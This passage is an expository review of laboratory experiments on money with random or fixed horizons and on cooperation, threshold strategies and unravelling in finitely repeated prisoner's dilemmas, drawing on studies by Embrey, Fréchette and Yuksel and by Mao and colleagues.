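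Jiang, Puzzello and Zhang (2021), in *How Long is Forever in the Laboratory?*, a Bank of Canada working paper, tested whether this is a problem in practice. Their participants took turns buying and selling goods in two markets, with a fixed supply of tokens. Some economies used random termination and others used block random termination. In a third version, everyone knew the number of periods, and payoffs shrank by a constant factor each period. At the end, the researchers paid participants the value of continuing, calculated from earlier market prices, so the tokens kept their value only if participants had valued them during the experiment.

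Participants used money under all three methods, so the known limit on a laboratory session does not seem to destroy the incentive to accept it, even though strict backward induction implies that it should. Inflation was also close to the predicted rate of zero under all three. Output was near its predicted level with both kinds of random termination but significantly lower with the fixed length. Welfare, which depends on the amount of trade in one of the markets, was generally below the prediction under every method and highest with random termination.

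The fixed-length version worked better than Fréchette and Yuksel's coordination game, probably because participants did not have to link the past to the future themselves. Jiang and colleagues point out that their formula automatically makes the final payment depend on earlier behaviour. They also describe a monetary experiment that ended with a separate game with several equilibria. Participants did not base their choices in that game on what had happened during trading.

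A similar approach can work in the prisoner's dilemma. Jiang and colleagues report that Bruttel and Kamecke ended a repeated dilemma after a fixed number of rounds and calculated the continuation payoffs from strategies that depended only on the previous round. Participants either stated these strategies or let a computer infer them from their choices. They tended to cooperate more than participants did with random termination.

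### How the first defection moves

Experiments with a known number of rounds have produced conflicting results on whether experience makes people defect earlier. Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that mutual defection began earlier as participants played more games. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round experiment, by contrast, the average first defection moved later, from between rounds 1 and 2 in the first game to between rounds 5 and 6 in the last.

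Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five earlier studies and ran an experiment in which participants played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds. In both versions of the game, each player earned 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the easy version, a lone defector earned 63 and a lone cooperator 22. In the difficult version, they earned 87 and 5.

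To measure how attractive cooperation is, Embrey and colleagues consider a player who expects the opponent to follow either the trigger strategy or permanent defection. They calculate how likely the trigger strategy must be for the player to do as well by following it as by always defecting. In the running dilemma with T rounds, the trigger strategy earns 2T against itself and −1 against permanent defection, while permanent defection earns 3 and 0. The required probability p therefore satisfies

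2Tp − (1 − p) = 3p, so p = 1/(2T − 2).

The minimum confidence in the opponent that makes cooperation better than defecting from the start is 1/6 with four rounds and only 1/18 with ten. Defecting only in the last round would pay slightly more than cooperating throughout.

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game require the same confidence.

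| Game | Required probability that the opponent uses the trigger strategy | Round-1 cooperation, games 1–15 | Round-1 cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

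First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games that require 41%, although one is twice as long as the other. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, not because people find it harder to reason backwards through eight rounds than four.

#### Learning to cooperate and learning to defect

Participants who cooperate in a finite game usually end up using a threshold strategy. They cooperate until a chosen round, as long as the opponent does too, and defect from then on. At first, many behave less consistently, for instance by defecting early and then trying to cooperate again. In the easy eight-round game, threshold strategies accounted for 57% of play in the first game and 89% in the last. Embrey and colleagues found that this share increased in every study they examined with games of at least four rounds.

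Experience can seem to have opposite effects on when participants first defect. Participants who learn to use a threshold strategy make fewer early defections, which moves the average first defection later. Those who already use one learn to defect just before their opponents, since the best reply to a player who defects from round 6 is to defect from round 5. In the easy eight-round game, the average round of first defection hardly changed between the first and second halves of the experiment. But among pairs that cooperated in round 1, the most common round of first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

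At that rate, a laboratory session is too short to show whether cooperation would eventually disappear. Embrey and colleagues therefore fitted a learning model to each participant and used it to simulate longer play. The simulated players have beliefs about which strategies their opponents use, update them after every game, and usually choose a strategy with a high expected payoff. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after 1,000 games, but cooperation in round 4 had fallen to about 20%, and it was still declining in every round. In the other three versions, first-round cooperation soon fell below 10%.

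The payoffs had a larger effect on the speed of unravelling than differences between the participants. When Embrey and colleagues applied the difficult payoffs to the simulated players from the easy eight-round game, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. Removing the most cooperative players from the simulation made much less difference.

### Twenty days of the same dilemma

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) followed actual players for much longer. They recruited participants online and had them play 20 ten-round games a day on 20 consecutive weekdays. In each round, both players earned 5 if they cooperated and 3 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1. The 94 people who completed the experiment played about 375 games each.

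During the first week, most players adopted threshold strategies and began to defect earlier. After about day 7, the distribution of first defections no longer changed significantly from day to day. Cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 still declined slightly during each day's session, but largely recovered at the start of the next one. In 15% to 20% of games, neither player ever defected.

Mao and colleagues attribute this stability to 36 players, almost 40% of the total, who kept cooperating until their opponent defected. From day 7 on, each did so in at least 80% of games. They earned significantly less than the other players on every day after the first, and most said in a final survey that they had refused to defect first.

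A calculation with the experiment's payoffs shows how such a group can stop the unravelling. Suppose that 40% of players never defect first and that the rest, who are selfish, all defect from round m. A selfish player who defects one round before the others can expect a total of 2m + 30 points. One who waits until round 10 can expect 1.2m + 36.4, losing a little against other selfish players but earning more from the cooperators. Defecting earlier is better if m is 9, the two are equal if m is 8, and waiting is better if m is 7 or less. Selfish players therefore have no reason to keep defecting earlier and earlier. The less cooperative strategies that Mao and colleagues observed mostly began defecting in rounds 7 to 10, which fits this calculation well.

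The result may depend on the setting. The same people returned every day, in two separate groups that began with 56 and 57 members, so over 400 games each pair would meet about seven times on average. The players were anonymous but could have guessed that they would meet the same people again, which Mao and colleagues acknowledge may have increased cooperation. The payoffs and the length of the games also favoured cooperation. Even so, the study's direct observations over 20 days are better evidence about long-run behaviour in such games than a simulation based on 30 games, and they show that unravelling can stop while cooperation is still common.

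### Explanations that fit the behaviour

Backward induction correctly predicts very little cooperation in the last round and the direction in which first defections move, but it predicts play in the early rounds badly when games are long and payoffs are favourable. Limited memory is not a promising explanation for the cooperation in these experiments, because people who use threshold strategies evidently keep track of the rounds, and games of eight or ten rounds are short enough for them to do so.

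The sharp drop in cooperation in the last three rounds of Normann and Wallace's experiment fits Rubinstein's view that people may disregard a distant end and respond to it only when it is near. However, players who understand the end perfectly can also wait until the last few rounds to defect if they expect their opponents to cooperate until then. The timing of defection alone cannot show whether players ignored the last round or planned for it.

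Doubt about the opponent's type, as in the model of Kreps and colleagues, has stronger support. Mao and colleagues found many players who never wanted to defect first, which gave the others good reason to take them into account. However, the model does not describe how players learn. Its players begin with fixed beliefs about how common each type is, whereas Embrey and colleagues' participants changed their expectations considerably from game to game.

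Radner's approximate equilibrium also fits part of the evidence. In the easy eight-round game, several threshold strategies had similar expected payoffs, so players lost little by choosing one slightly worse than the best. This helps explain why cooperation unravelled slowly in that game but quickly with the difficult payoffs. It does not explain the resilient cooperators, who gave up substantial earnings every day for almost four weeks. Some of them probably valued fairness or cooperation for its own sake, but such preferences do not explain most cooperation. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments designed to separate reciprocity from strategic motives, and both found that people cooperated mainly for strategic reasons.

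For the remaining players, the experiments cannot distinguish tolerance for small losses from a belief that many opponents will cooperate. A player might cooperate through round 7 and defect from round 8 for either reason. To tell the two apart, researchers would also have to measure what players expect their opponents to do and check whether players still choose the same strategy when it is clearly not the best reply to those expectations.
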